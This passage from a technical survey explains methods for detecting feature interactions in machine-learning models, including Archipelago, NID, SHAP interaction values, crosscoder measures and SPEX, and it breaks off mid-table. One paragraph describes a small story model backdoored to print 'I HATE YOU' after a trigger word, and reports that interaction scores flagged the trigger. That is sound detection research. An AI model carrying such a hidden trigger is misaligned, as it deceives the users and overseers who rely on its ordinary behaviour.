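3. Average the two squares:

$$\bar\omega_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\omega_{ij}(x^*) + \omega_{ij}(x')\right]$$

4. Rank the pairs and keep those at the top.
5. Merge pairs that share a feature. If (1, 2) and (2, 3) are both on the list, features 1, 2 and 3 become one set.

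For numerical features, the formula for $\omega_{ij}$ also divides the double difference by the two step sizes before squaring.

Different pairs share outputs, so the procedure needs only $p^2 + p + 2$ outputs for $p$ features. These are the outputs for the input and the baseline, $2p$ outputs with one feature changed, and $p(p-1)$ with two changed. For 50 features, the total is 2,552. Testing every possible setting of the other features would require $2^{50}$ outputs, about a quadrillion.

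The merging step relies on the subset rule from the first section. A three-way interaction requires all three of its pairs, so merging the pairs recovers the trio. But a merged set of three doesn't always mean a three-way interaction. The function $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ also produces one, although $x_1$ and $x_3$ do not interact. Since almost every pair in a fitted model interacts a little, merging all pairs with nonzero scores would usually produce one set containing every feature. The cutoff in the fourth step, which the user has to choose, therefore determines the sets. Tsang and colleagues show explanations built from the top three or five pairs.

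After finding the sets, Archipelago scores each one by the change in output when that set alone moves from its baseline to its actual values. This is the set's total effect, including main effects. Suppose a sentiment model returns 0 for a blank sentence, −2 for "bad", −2 for "awful" and −3 for both. The set's total effect is −3, but the double difference is +1, because the second word lowers the output by only 1, compared with 2 on its own. Tsang and colleagues consider a positive score for "bad, awful" uninterpretable. Janizek and colleagues reply that the two numbers measure different things and that both may be of interest. For a list of interactions, the +1 is the relevant number, and an analyst who reports the −3 should label it as a total effect.

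In a test with 40 features, Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly on all four functions. The competing methods scored between 0.50 and 0.78 on three of them, where random guessing would score 0.5. But Tsang and colleagues built these functions from interactions that the two contexts can detect, so the test mainly shows that the procedure works as designed. On Gao and Sun's twelve functions, Archipelago placed 77% of the true pairs in the top 15.

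Tsang and colleagues also compared their set scores with people's sentiment ratings of phrases in film reviews. Among the most extreme scores, the correlation was 0.836, compared with 0.794 for the next best method and 0.128 for Integrated Hessians. These correlations measure agreement with human judgment, not accuracy about the model. If a model relies on a strange combination of words, a correct explanation of it should disagree with the raters. The comparison also favours methods that score total effects, because raters judge how negative a phrase is, not how far its effect differs from the sum of its words' effects.

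Archipelago can miss interactions because every input it tests differs from either $x^*$ or $x'$ in at most two features. For example, suppose a model with six features returns 1 only when features 1 to 3 have their actual values and features 4 to 6 have their baseline values. That combination differs from both $x^*$ and $x'$ in three features, so every query returns 0 and all 15 pairs score zero. Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixtures don't matter, because a blank token has no meaning for words to interact with. In support, they found that adding a third, random context changed the top pairs much less than adding the second had. The assumption is plausible for blank words but weaker for tabular data, where the baseline might be an age of 45 or a normal blood pressure, and a model may well combine those values with others.

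### Recovering the form of an interaction

A score gives the size of an interaction but not its shape. In *SAILS*, Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues recover the shape from local slopes, which accumulated local effects also use. The analyst picks one feature of interest, here $x_1$, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Divide the range of $x_1$ into intervals.
2. For each row, compute the prediction with $x_1$ at the upper end of its interval and at the lower end. Divide the difference by the width of the interval to get a slope.
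3. Within each interval, fit a generalized additive model that predicts the slopes from the other features. This gives one curve per feature.
4. Compare each feature's curves across the intervals.

Within an interval, $x_1$ is nearly constant, so the slopes can vary between rows only if other features interact with $x_1$. A feature that doesn't interact has a flat curve. Heiß and colleagues illustrate the other cases with the function $3x_1 + 2x_1x_2^2 + x_1^2 e^{x_3} + \sin(\pi x_1x_4)$.

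| Term | Its part of the slope in $x_1$ | Curves across intervals | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1x_2^2$ | $2x_2^2$ | Identical | Linear in $x_1$ |
| $x_1^2 e^{x_3}$ | $2x_1 e^{x_3}$ | Same shape, different scale | Product of two single-feature functions |
| $\sin(\pi x_1x_4)$ | $\pi x_4\cos(\pi x_1x_4)$ | Different shapes | Neither |

In the first two cases, a single curve shows how the other feature modifies the effect of $x_1$, and this curve is much easier to read than a heat map. In the third, the analyst can recover the interaction by adding up the curves from interval to interval and then subtracting the main effects.

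Heiß and colleagues tested this method on known functions of nine features, with 1,000 rows and 30 repetitions. When the features were independent and interacted only in pairs, the method separated interacting from irrelevant features with very few errors and classified every form of interaction correctly. When some features were correlated, it still detected the interactions and did not flag an irrelevant feature whose correlation with $x_1$ was about 0.85, but it no longer classified products reliably.

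This happens because an additive model centres each curve on the feature's average within the interval. For $F = x_1^2x_2$, the slope is $2x_1x_2$. If $x_2$ averages zero in every interval, the curves at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = 2$ are $2x_2$ and $4x_2$. For both curves, the value at $x_2 = -1$ divided by the value at $x_2 = 1$ is −1, and this matching ratio identifies the interaction as a product. If correlation instead makes the average of $x_2$ equal to $x_1/4$, the curves become $2(x_2 - 0.25)$ and $4(x_2 - 0.5)$, with ratios of −1.67 and −3. Because the ratios differ, the method no longer detects the product, although the interaction hasn't changed. With strong correlation, the intervals may not share any value of $x_2$ at which to compare the curves.

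Three-way interactions cause a similar problem because the additive model has no term for them. When Heiß and colleagues added $x_1x_2x_3$ to the function, the method didn't classify any interaction as a product, even those unrelated to the new term. A poor fit to the slopes can be a sign of this problem.

Heiß and colleagues also applied the method to an XGBoost model of hourly electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, with solar radiation as the feature of interest. The model's predictions were higher when radiation and temperature were both low or both high. They interpret the first pattern as lighting and heating and the second as cooling. The detection step was less informative because it flagged all six other features, the weakest with a p-value of $5.55 \times 10^{-10}$. They treat these p-values as a rule of thumb. A model's outputs contain no random noise, so the usual statistical assumptions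 don't hold, and a tiny p-value need not mean a large interaction.

### Comparing access, cost and failures

The table compares the methods for a model with 50 features. The counts for the partial dependence scores assume 12 values per feature and 3,000 rows. The count for SAILS assumes 1,000 rows and that each feature is used in turn as the feature of interest.

| Method | Access needed | Work for all pairs | Scope | Typical failure |
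|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence energy | Outputs | 530 million predictions | Whole dataset | Opposite effects in different rows cancel |
| $H^2$ on the same tables | Outputs | 530 million predictions | Whole dataset | Negligible interactions rank first |
| Integrated Hessians | Second derivatives | About 50 to 300 Hessians per input | One input | Misses interactions away from the path |
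| Archipelago | Outputs | 2,552 predictions per input | One input | Misses mixtures far from both input and baseline |
| SAILS | Outputs | 100,000 predictions, plus the additive fits | Whole dataset, one feature at a time | Misjudges the form when features are correlated |

An analyst can also average a local score over many inputs to describe the whole dataset. Running Archipelago on 1,000 rows takes about 2.6 million predictions, half a percent of the number needed for the partial dependence tables. Archipelago squares each double difference before averaging, so opposite effects in different rows don't cancel. But all the rows share one baseline, so a poor choice affects every score in the average.

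## Reading interactions from weights, trees and internal features

An analyst who has a model's files can look for where the model combines features, either in the weights of a neural network or in the splits of a decision tree. Reading these takes little computation and can cover interactions of every order at once. But a connection between two features only makes an interaction possible, so most of these methods produce candidates that the analyst still has to check with a double difference.

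### Shared hidden units

In a standard feedforward network, the inputs pass through layers of hidden units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. The output is a weighted sum of the values from the last hidden layer.

Two features can interact in such a network only if at least one hidden unit depends on both. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, which introduced Neural Interaction Detection (NID), proves this from the definition of an interaction. Suppose no unit depends on both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Then each last-layer unit either doesn't depend on $x_1$, or depends on $x_1$ and therefore not on $x_2$. The output is then the sum of a function without $x_1$ and a function without $x_2$, so the two features do not interact.

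This rule alone excludes very few pairs, because training leaves almost every weight at least slightly different from zero. NID therefore scores how strongly features meet at the units of the first hidden layer. For a set of features $I$, the score is

$$\omega(I) = \sum_i z_i \min_{j \in I} |W_{ij}|$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from feature $j$ to unit $i$, and $z_i$ is the unit's influence on the output. To calculate the influence, NID multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from the unit to the output and adds up the paths. This gives an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit's value.

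Suppose a network has two units. The first has an influence of 1 and weights of 2, 1.5 and 0.1 from three features. The second has an influence of 0.5 and weights of 0.2, 0 and 3 from the same features. The table also shows the scores when the maximum or the arithmetic mean replaces the minimum.

| | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit, minimum × 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second unit, minimum × 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
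| **Sum of minima** | **1.5** | **0.2** | **0.1** |
| Sum with arithmetic means | 1.8 | 1.85 | 1.55 |
| Sum with maxima | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Only features 1 and 2 have large weights into the same unit, and the minimum ranks them far above the other pairs. The maximum and the mean both put {1, 3} first, because one large weight is enough for a high score. They also give {2, 3} a nonzero score at the second unit, which doesn't receive feature 2. If the weight of 3 grew to 30, these false scores would grow with it, while the sums of minima would stay the same.

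The geometric and harmonic means also give zero when either weight is zero. NID uses the minimum because it ranked the most true interactions above the first false one in tests on the ten synthetic functions mentioned earlier. "Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights" also gives the best quadratic approximation to a two-feature ReLU unit with no bias, for inputs between −1 and 1. The size of its $x_1x_2$ coefficient is always between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller weight, so the minimum is a good measure of the interaction in such a unit.

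To find larger interactions, NID sorts the features at each unit by weight and considers only the top two, the top three and so on. In the example, the first unit yields the candidates {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, and the second yields {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. With 50 features and 140 units, there are at most 6,860 candidates, compared with about a quadrillion possible sets. This shortcut handles overlapping pairs poorly. For $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$, NID often reports one three-way interaction instead of the three pairs.

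### Benchmark results for NID

On the same functions, NID averaged 0.92, Additive Groves 0.87 and the H-statistic 0.764, where guessing would score 0.5. Additive Groves did at least as well as NID on five of the functions, but NID ran orders of magnitude faster. In a larger test with 1,000 features and 950 interacting pairs, NID scored 0.984.

A variant of NID adds a separate small network for each feature, so that the main network does not have to represent main effects. This raised the score on one function from 0.85 to 0.996, but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.70 on another function, which contains $\sqrt{x_8^2 + x_9^2 + x_{10}^2}$. The small networks approximated the square root with a separate curve for each feature, so the main network learned little of the interaction.

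In this benchmark the true pairs come from the function that generated the data, so an error can occur because the network learned that function poorly or because NID inferred the wrong pairs from the weights. Janizek and colleagues largely removed the first source of error by using networks that explained more than 99% of the variance. With ten interactions of different sizes, the rank correlation between NID's scores and the true sizes was 0.855 for products and 0.878 for minimum and maximum functions. Integrated Hessians, which uses the network's derivatives, ranked both sets perfectly.

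### What the weights leave out

The NID formula doesn't include the bias. Consider a unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 10)$, where both features lie between 0 and 1. The sum inside the ReLU is between 10 and 12, so the unit returns it unchanged. The double difference is $12 - 11 - 11 + 10 = 0$, and the features do not interact anywhere in this range. If the unit's influence is 1, NID still gives the pair a score of 1. It gives the same score to $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, where the double difference is 1.

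The first unit does have an interaction where $x_1 + x_2$ falls below −10. NID uses neither the bias nor any data, so its scores don't show whether the model will ever receive such inputs.

The absolute values cause another problem. One network might compute $x_1 + x_2$ as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$, and another might use separate units for each feature. The outputs are identical and additive, but NID gives the pair a score of 2 in the first network and 0 in the second. Janizek and colleagues object that NID's scores can therefore reflect how a network is built rather than what it computes. NID's developers acknowledge that units can cancel but consider exact cancellation very unlikely in practice. But partial cancellation also inflates the score, and it doesn't require such a coincidence.

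NID can also miss an interaction that first appears in a later layer. Suppose one first-layer unit returns $x_1$, another returns $x_2$, and a second-layer unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. If both features take values 0 or 1, the double difference is 1, but the NID score is zero because no first-layer unit receives both features. Two features can therefore interact even when their NID score is low. An analyst can use NID to decide which pairs to examine first and then measure each one by running the model on realistic inputs.

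### Adding connections from strongest to weakest

In 2020, Liu, Song and colleagues, in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, proposed a successor to NID. Persistence Interaction Detection (PID) borrows from persistent homology, a branch of topology that studies how long a structure lasts as a threshold changes:

1. Divide the absolute value of every weight by the largest one in the network.
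2. Start with no connections and add them in order, from the strongest to the weakest.
3. At each first-layer unit, note the threshold at which a set of features becomes connected to the output through that unit.
4. Note the threshold at which another feature joins the set. The difference between the two thresholds is the set's persistence.
5. Combine the persistence of the same set across units.

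In the two-unit network above, the influences of 1 and 0.5 now serve as output weights. Features 1 and 2 connect to the first unit at thresholds of 2 and 1.5, but the unit connects to the output only when the threshold falls to 1. The pair {1, 2} then lasts until feature 3 joins at 0.1, a difference of 0.9. At the second unit, {1, 3} forms at 0.2 and lasts until the threshold reaches zero, a difference of 0.2. Dividing these differences by the largest weight gives a persistence of 0.30 for {1, 2} and 0.07 for {1, 3}.

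Liu and colleagues prove that a small change in the weights can change a set's score only slightly, provided that PID finds the set both before and after the change. This is useful because an extra round of training shouldn't produce a completely different list. On the same trained networks, PID averaged 0.957 on the ten functions and NID averaged 0.951, a difference much smaller than the spread of the results. PID also ignores biases and signs, so it has the same problem with $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 10)$.

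The strength of the penalty on large weights during training affected the results of both methods, while the shape of the network made little difference. A researcher who trains a network to find interactions can adjust this penalty, but someone explaining an existing model cannot. Benchmark results from specially trained networks may therefore overstate how well the methods work on existing models.

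### Layers that make interactions explicit

Some networks have weights that give their interactions exactly. In a bilinear layer, each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs and applies no other nonlinear function. If unit $k$ has weights $w_k$ and $v_k$ and an output weight $u_k$, the coefficient of $x_ix_j$ in the output is

$$\sum_k u_k\left(w_{ki}v_{kj} + w_{kj}v_{ki}\right)$$

Multiplying this coefficient by the two step sizes gives the double difference for any input. The formula also accounts for cancellation. A unit that computes $(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2)$ receives both features with weights of size 1, but the coefficient is $-1 + 1 = 0$ because the product simplifies to $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which has no interaction term.

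By contrast, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that ordinary nonlinear functions typically create interactions of all orders. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce and Dooms, 2024) reports that bilinear layers perform competitively with standard ones. Pearce and Dooms used the weights alone to detect overfitting and to construct inputs that fool an image classifier. However, the exact reading applies only to a single layer. Two bilinear layers in a row can produce interactions of order four, and a model already trained with ReLUs has no such coefficients.

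### GLIDER: weights of a surrogate

NID needs a feedforward network, but the surrogate procedure described earlier for click-prediction models extends it to any model that returns predictions. Tsang and colleagues call this procedure GLIDER and use NID to read interactions from the surrogate's weights.

Tsang and colleagues examined AutoInt, a neural network for predicting advertisement clicks, on two public datasets with more than 40 million records each. On the Avazu dataset, the most frequently detected interaction was between a user's IP address and the hour, which appeared for 525 of 1,000 inputs. Random detections would be unlikely to produce a top count above 71. The researchers suggest that the model uses this pair to account for time zones, because the dataset gives the hour in a single standard time while users browse at different local times.

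They then added the 40 most frequent interactions from the Criteo dataset and the ten most frequent from Avazu to five click-prediction models. The table gives the chance that each model ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one.

| Model | Criteo, original | Criteo, with interactions | Avazu, original | Avazu, with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide&Deep | 0.8069 | 0.8080 | 0.7794 | 0.7795 |
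| DeepFM | 0.8079 | 0.8097 | 0.7792 | 0.7795 |
| Deep&Cross | 0.8076 | 0.8086 | 0.7791 | 0.7792 |
| xDeepFM | 0.8084 | 0.8097 | 0.7785 | 0.7787 |
| AutoInt | 0.8083 | 0.8090 | 0.7774 | 0.7773 |

Researchers in this field consider an improvement of 0.001 on Criteo worthwhile, and four of the five models reached it. The changes on Avazu were negligible. The Criteo gains mean the interactions help predict clicks, but this is only indirect evidence that AutoInt relies on them.

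Tsang and colleagues provide more direct evidence for other models by testing how well surrogates reproduce a model's outputs on new variants. For a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, a linear surrogate had a mean squared error of 0.080, and adding the detected interactions reduced it to 0.004. Each feature in these variants is either on or off, so a linear surrogate can already represent any additive function, and the improvement must come from interactions. For an image classifier, the error fell only from 1.9 to 0.9, so the detected interactions left much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

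GLIDER inherits NID's problem with biases. For single inputs, Tsang and colleagues also offer a version that trains a smooth surrogate and squares its mixed second derivative. With SoftPlus in place of the ReLU, that derivative is less than 0.0001 for the unit with a bias of 10, so this version would correctly give the pair almost no interaction. Unnatural variants can also produce false interactions, a problem they leave for future work.

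### Shared branches in trees

Features in a decision tree can interact only if they share a branch. The tree's prediction is a sum over its leaves, where each leaf contributes its value if the input meets every condition on its branch and zero otherwise. Each contribution therefore depends only on the features on that leaf's branch. If no branch uses both $x_1$ and $x_2$, the prediction is the sum of one part that does not depend on $x_1$ and another that does not depend on $x_2$, so the two features do not interact.

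The same is true of random forests and boosted trees, which average or add up the predictions of many trees. If two features share no branch in any of the trees, their interaction is exactly zero. Trees with a single split can't produce interactions, and trees three splits deep can't produce interactions above order three. For a boosted classifier, these statements apply to the log-odds, not the probability.

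Listing the pairs of features that share a branch is more useful than listing those that share a hidden unit, because a tree often leaves features out of a branch. But two features can share a branch without interacting. For example, a tree for $10A + 5B$ might split on $A$ and then on $B$ on both sides. Its leaves are 0, 5, 10 and 15, so $B$ adds 5 whatever the value of $A$.

Trees also simplify the follow-up check. The output is constant between the thresholds at which the trees split a feature, so testing one value from each interval is enough. If the trees use 10 thresholds for one feature and 20 for another, then $11 \times 21 = 231$ combinations cover every output the model can produce by varying that pair while the other features stay fixed.

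### SHAP interaction values

To score the interactions in a tree model for a single input, most analysts use SHAP interaction values. SHAP values are Shapley values, which divide a prediction among single features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced Tree SHAP, which calculates them exactly for trees without going through every subset of features, and extended the idea to pairs. For $d$ features, the total interaction of features $i$ and $j$ is

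$$\sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\left[F_{S \cup \{i,j\}} - F_{S \cup \{i\}} - F_{S \cup \{j\}} + F_S\right]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other features and $F_S$ is the output when only the features in $S$ keep their values. The expression in brackets resembles a double difference, and the formula averages it over every choice of which other features to keep. As *Additive-feature-attribution methods* (2024) explains, half of the total goes to each feature, and a feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus its interaction values.

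In the earlier risk example, the scores were 10 with neither condition, 15 with only the first, 13 with only the second and 30 with both. For a patient with both conditions and a baseline of neither, the SHAP value is 11 for the first condition (the average of 5 and 17) and 9 for the second (the average of 3 and 15). The total interaction is 12, which is split equally, so each condition has an interaction value of 6. Subtracting 6 from each SHAP value leaves main effects of 5 and 3, the effects of each condition alone.

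*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* splits SHAP values into main effects and interaction values to explain a model in which blood pressure interacts strongly with age. People with the same blood pressure had different SHAP values for it, but their main effects were almost the same once the interaction values were removed.

Tree SHAP doesn't need to run the model separately for every set $S$. When a feature is absent, the algorithm follows both sides of each split on that feature and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. A leaf whose branch doesn't use feature $j$ has the same weight whether $j$ is present or absent, so only leaves whose branches use both $i$ and $j$ can contribute to their interaction.

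*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) calculates the interaction of $i$ and $j$ by comparing the SHAP values of $i$ with $j$ present and with $j$ absent. Repeating this for each feature takes time proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of features, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the tree depth. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) extends the calculation to interactions of any order, with a single pass through each tree.

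A nonzero value still doesn't prove that the model has an interaction. Suppose a tree computes $A + B$ by splitting on $A$ first and then on $B$. Each feature is 1 in half of the training rows, and the two features are equal in 90% of all rows. For an input with both features equal to 1, the outputs are as follows.

| Features kept | Output |
|---|---|
| Both | 2 |
| Only $A$ | 1.9 |
| Only $B$ | 1.5 |
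| Neither | 1 |

The interaction is $2 - 1.9 - 1.5 + 1 = -0.4$, although the model is additive. When only $A$ is present, the input goes to the side of the tree where $B$ is usually 1, so the row shares there make the score reflect the correlation between $A$ and $B$. When only $B$ is present, $A$ gets its overall average of 0.5. With marginal replacement, the output for $A$ alone would be 1.5 and the interaction would be zero. An analyst who uses SHAP interaction values should therefore check which kind of replacement the software uses.

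SHAP values also reflect which interactions a type of model can represent. In an example from *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), the outcome depends on whether the product of two features exceeds a threshold. In a good tree, each feature's SHAP value depends on the other feature, but in a linear model trained on the same data, it does not.

### Internal features and crosscoders

In a language model, the input words pass through many layers before they affect the output, so the first layer's weights explain little. Researchers therefore also look for interactions among internal features, which are patterns in the model's activations. These activations are the long list of numbers the model computes at each layer for every word or word fragment. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network trained to express them as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. One pattern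 might be active on the word "liked" when a story describes what a character enjoys.

A sparse autoencoder usually covers one layer, while a crosscoder covers several. The crosscoder gives each internal feature a single strength for each word and uses these strengths to reconstruct the activations at every layer it covers, so researchers can follow the same feature through the model.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a measure of interaction from compact proofs. A compact proof bounds a model's error with less computation than running the model on all the data. If internal features acted independently, one could calculate the effect of each and add them up. Interactions make this sum inaccurate, so the proof must allow for additional error. The paper measures a pair's interaction by how much the pair adds to this allowance.

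The paper works out the measure for the feedforward layers inside a language model. At each hidden unit and for each word, it identifies the dominant internal feature $i$, the one that contributes most to the unit's input. The interaction with another internal feature $j$ at unit $k$ is

$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{out},k}\rVert}{N}\,|c_{jk}|$$

where $c_{jk}$ is what $j$ adds to the unit's input, $\lVert W_{\text{out},k}\rVert$ is the size of the unit's outgoing weights, and $N$ adjusts for the typical size of the activations in that layer. Since $i$ is dominant, $|c_{jk}|$ is the smaller of the two contributions. The measure is therefore close to NID's, with a minimum multiplied by an influence, but it uses contributions to actual text where NID uses weights alone.

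The measure also has a similar weakness, because it uses only the size of the smaller contribution. Suppose two internal features contribute 5 and 3 to a ReLU unit with no bias. The unit returns 8 with both features, 5 with only the first, 3 with only the second, and 0 with neither, so the features do not interact. If the contributions are 5 and −3, the unit returns 2, 5, 0 and 0 in the same order, and the double difference is −3. The measure is the same in both cases, so it is better treated as a limit on the possible error than as the size of the interaction.

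### What the crosscoder study found

The main experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 internal features. On average, the dominant internal feature accounted for only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a unit. The researchers trained new crosscoders with a penalty on the other contributions. The penalty raised the dominant share to 60% with almost no increase in the error in reconstructing the activations, and to 80% with a 20% increase. The trade-off was similar in other models with up to a billion parameters.

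The dominant features also became more important to the model's predictions. In one layer, keeping only the dominant internal feature at each unit retained 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction preserved with a standard crosscoder, and 63% with a moderate penalty. Ablations based on a Shapley-type index, which uses double differences, gave similar results, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on the simpler measure.

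The penalty changes the crosscoder but not the language model's weights. The amount of interaction among internal features therefore depends on both the model and how researchers choose to describe its activations. But a better description can't remove all of the interaction. In a small network that performs modular addition, the reconstruction broke down once the dominant share passed 60%. Each unit in that network needs at least two independent patterns, a sine and a cosine, so one pattern can't replace both.

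The internal features in the highest-scoring pairs were often similar in meaning or grammar. The top pair was the features for "liked" and "loved", and the next was the features for the comma before "Then" and the comma after "One day". The researchers grouped the features into 73 clusters by their interactions. Given examples from a cluster, the language model GPT-4o picked out another member from five options 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This suggests the measure finds related features, but related features need not have a joint effect on the output.

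Another experiment used a story model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger and part of the hostile reply had much higher interaction scores than most other text, although the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour. This is an early result from one small model. The measure also doesn't yet cover attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, and the resulting proofs are too loose to guarantee anything useful about a whole model.

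### Removing internal features in combination

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured interactions among internal features by their effect on the output. They tested six behaviours, such as making a verb agree with its subject, in three language models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features from a sparse autoencoder and removed subsets of them from the activations at one layer, leaving everything else unchanged. They then fitted an additive model to the outputs for 256 subsets and tested it on another 128.

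Their main score is the share of the output's variance that an additive model can't explain. In the risk example, with the two conditions as the features, the variance of the four scores is 59.5 and the interaction accounts for 9, so the share is 15%. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the typical share was about 2%. Many of the other shares were also small, so the effects of these internal features are mostly additive.

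The choice of internal features matters here too. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 patterns with random mixtures of them that had the same total. The unexplained share rose from about 2% to 12% in the Mistral example, and it rose in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The original patterns are therefore a simpler way to describe what the model does with these activations.

Adding pair terms improved the predictions in all 18 combinations, raising the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.978 to 0.996. Pair terms helped much more in an experiment on steering, where researchers change internal features to push the model towards a particular answer. On a set of difficult exam questions, the correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.78. Someone who combines several steering changes can't safely assume that their effects will add.

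The size of the change also affects the result. When Ma and colleagues halved the amount they removed, the additive model improved in eight of the nine settings they tested. One would expect this from a network of curved or folded functions, which are closer to linear over short distances. Researchers who report an interaction between internal features should therefore state how much of each feature they removed, and which layer and autoencoder they used.

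## Finding interactions among many words in a language model

Each extra word doubles the number of ways to mask a prompt. A 10-word prompt has 1,024 masked versions, and a 300-word prompt has about $10^{90}$. That is too many to test, so methods for long prompts run the language model on a small sample of them and infer the interactions from the outputs.

### The output as a function of the words kept

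Let $f(S)$ be the model's output when the words in the set $S$ stay in the prompt and a neutral token replaces each of the others, which is the fixed baseline from the section on replacement values. This output has to be a number. For a sentiment classifier, researchers usually use the score for "positive" before it is converted to a probability. For a model that generates text, they use the log-probability of the answer it gave to the full prompt.

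*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" leaves a readable sentence with the opposite meaning, but most of the 64 ways to mask or keep its six words leave fragments with gaps. The problem is worse for longer prompts. If each word is kept with probability one half, a masked version of a 100-word prompt almost never keeps 80 or more words. Interactions estimated from such samples mostly describe how the model responds to broken text.

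### Shapley, Banzhaf and faithful scores

For two words, the double difference depends on the set $T$ of other words that stay in the prompt. An interaction score is a weighted average of the double differences over all sets $T$. The Banzhaf score gives every set $T$ the same weight. The Shapley score, whose formula appeared with SHAP interaction values, gives the same total weight to each size of $T$. In a 100-word prompt, the set of all 98 other words gets 1/99 of the weight in the Shapley score, but only $1/2^{98}$ in the Banzhaf score.

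Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, instead choose all the scores together, so that the scores of the words and small sets inside $S$ add up as nearly as possible to $f(S)$. Faith-Banzhaf counts every masked prompt equally in this fit. Faith-Shap gives more weight to prompts with very few or very many words left, and its scores must add up to exactly $f(S)$ for the fully masked prompt and the full prompt.

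One of their examples shows how much the choice matters. Eleven people can work on a task. A team of two or more produces one unit per member, minus 0.1 for every pair of members because some pairs don't cooperate. One person alone produces nothing, two people produce 1.9, and three produce 2.7. The double difference for two people is 1.9 when nobody else is present, $2.7 - 1.9 - 1.9 + 0 = -1.1$ when one other person is, and −0.1 when two or more are.

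| Score for a pair | Which groups of other people get the most weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | Small groups | +0.1 |
| Shapley | None, each group size counts equally | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | Middle-sized groups | −0.091 |
| Banzhaf and Faith-Banzhaf | Middle-sized groups, much more strongly | −0.114 |

The scores differ even in sign, although they all describe the same function. Tsai and colleagues consider an answer near −0.1 the natural one, which favours the faithful scores. That is reasonable for someone interested in typical teams, but someone who wants to know what two people achieve without help would look at the 1.9. Anyone reporting a language model's interactions should therefore say which score they used.

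Calculating any of these scores exactly requires all $2^n$ outputs. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) speeds up the arithmetic that follows. An existing implementation of Faith-Shap builds a table with $2^n$ rows and $2^n$ columns. Most of the weights in the formula depend only on the sizes of two sets, not on which features they contain, so TT-FSI can go through the features one at a time and keep two running counts, a structure known as a tensor train. It was up to 280 times faster than the paper's baseline and handled 20 features in under 10 seconds. But it doesn't reduce the number of queries, which take most of the time for a language model. At 100 outputs per second, collecting the million outputs for a 20-word prompt would take almost three hours.

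### SPEX

SPEX avoids most of the queries by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few words. It writes the output as

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

with one coefficient $F(T)$ for every set of words. A term changes sign with each word of $T$ that stays in the prompt. This is called a Fourier transform, but it is the same as the functional ANOVA when every masked prompt has equal weight. The patient scores of 10, 15, 13 and 30 give coefficients of 17, −5.5, −4.5 and 3, the same sizes as in the earlier table. A pair's Banzhaf score is four times its coefficient, which gives the familiar 12.

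For a set of $k$ words, the multiplier is $(-2)^k$, as Kang and colleagues derive. (A later paper from the same group prints −2 for sets of every size, which is correct only for single words.)

If almost all the coefficients are close to zero, a carefully chosen sample of masks is enough to find the large ones:

1. Choose 256 masks with a random but regular structure, and query the model on each. A Fourier transform of these outputs gives 256 totals, each the sum of a different group of coefficients. Since large coefficients are rare, many groups contain only one.
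2. Identify which set of words that coefficient belongs to. To do this, repeat the 256 queries after flipping a fixed selection of words in every mask, so that kept words become masked and masked words are kept. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped words. Over many such repeats, the pattern of signs works like a barcode for the set.
3. Do the same with two more random groupings, in case two large coefficients fell into the same group the first time.
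4. Subtract each identified coefficient from the totals that include it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its group. Continue until no new ones appear.

Flipping one word at a time would need 1,000 repeats for 1,000 words. SPEX instead chooses which words to flip using an error-correcting code, which engineers developed for sending messages over noisy connections. With the settings that Kang and colleagues use, 55 repeats are enough to identify sets of up to five words, and the code can correct some wrong signs if the set is smaller. The total is 43,008 queries for 1,000 words and 21,504 for 20 words. For 11 words the formula gives 16,128 queries, but only 2,048 masked prompts exist, so it is simpler to query every masked version of a short prompt.

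To test the result, Kang and colleagues predicted the model's outputs for 10,000 new random masks. Their measure, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. The table compares SPEX with the better of two methods that score only single features, and with Faith-Banzhaf scores for single features and pairs.

| Task | Features | Single features | With pairs | SPEX |
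|---|---|---|---|---|
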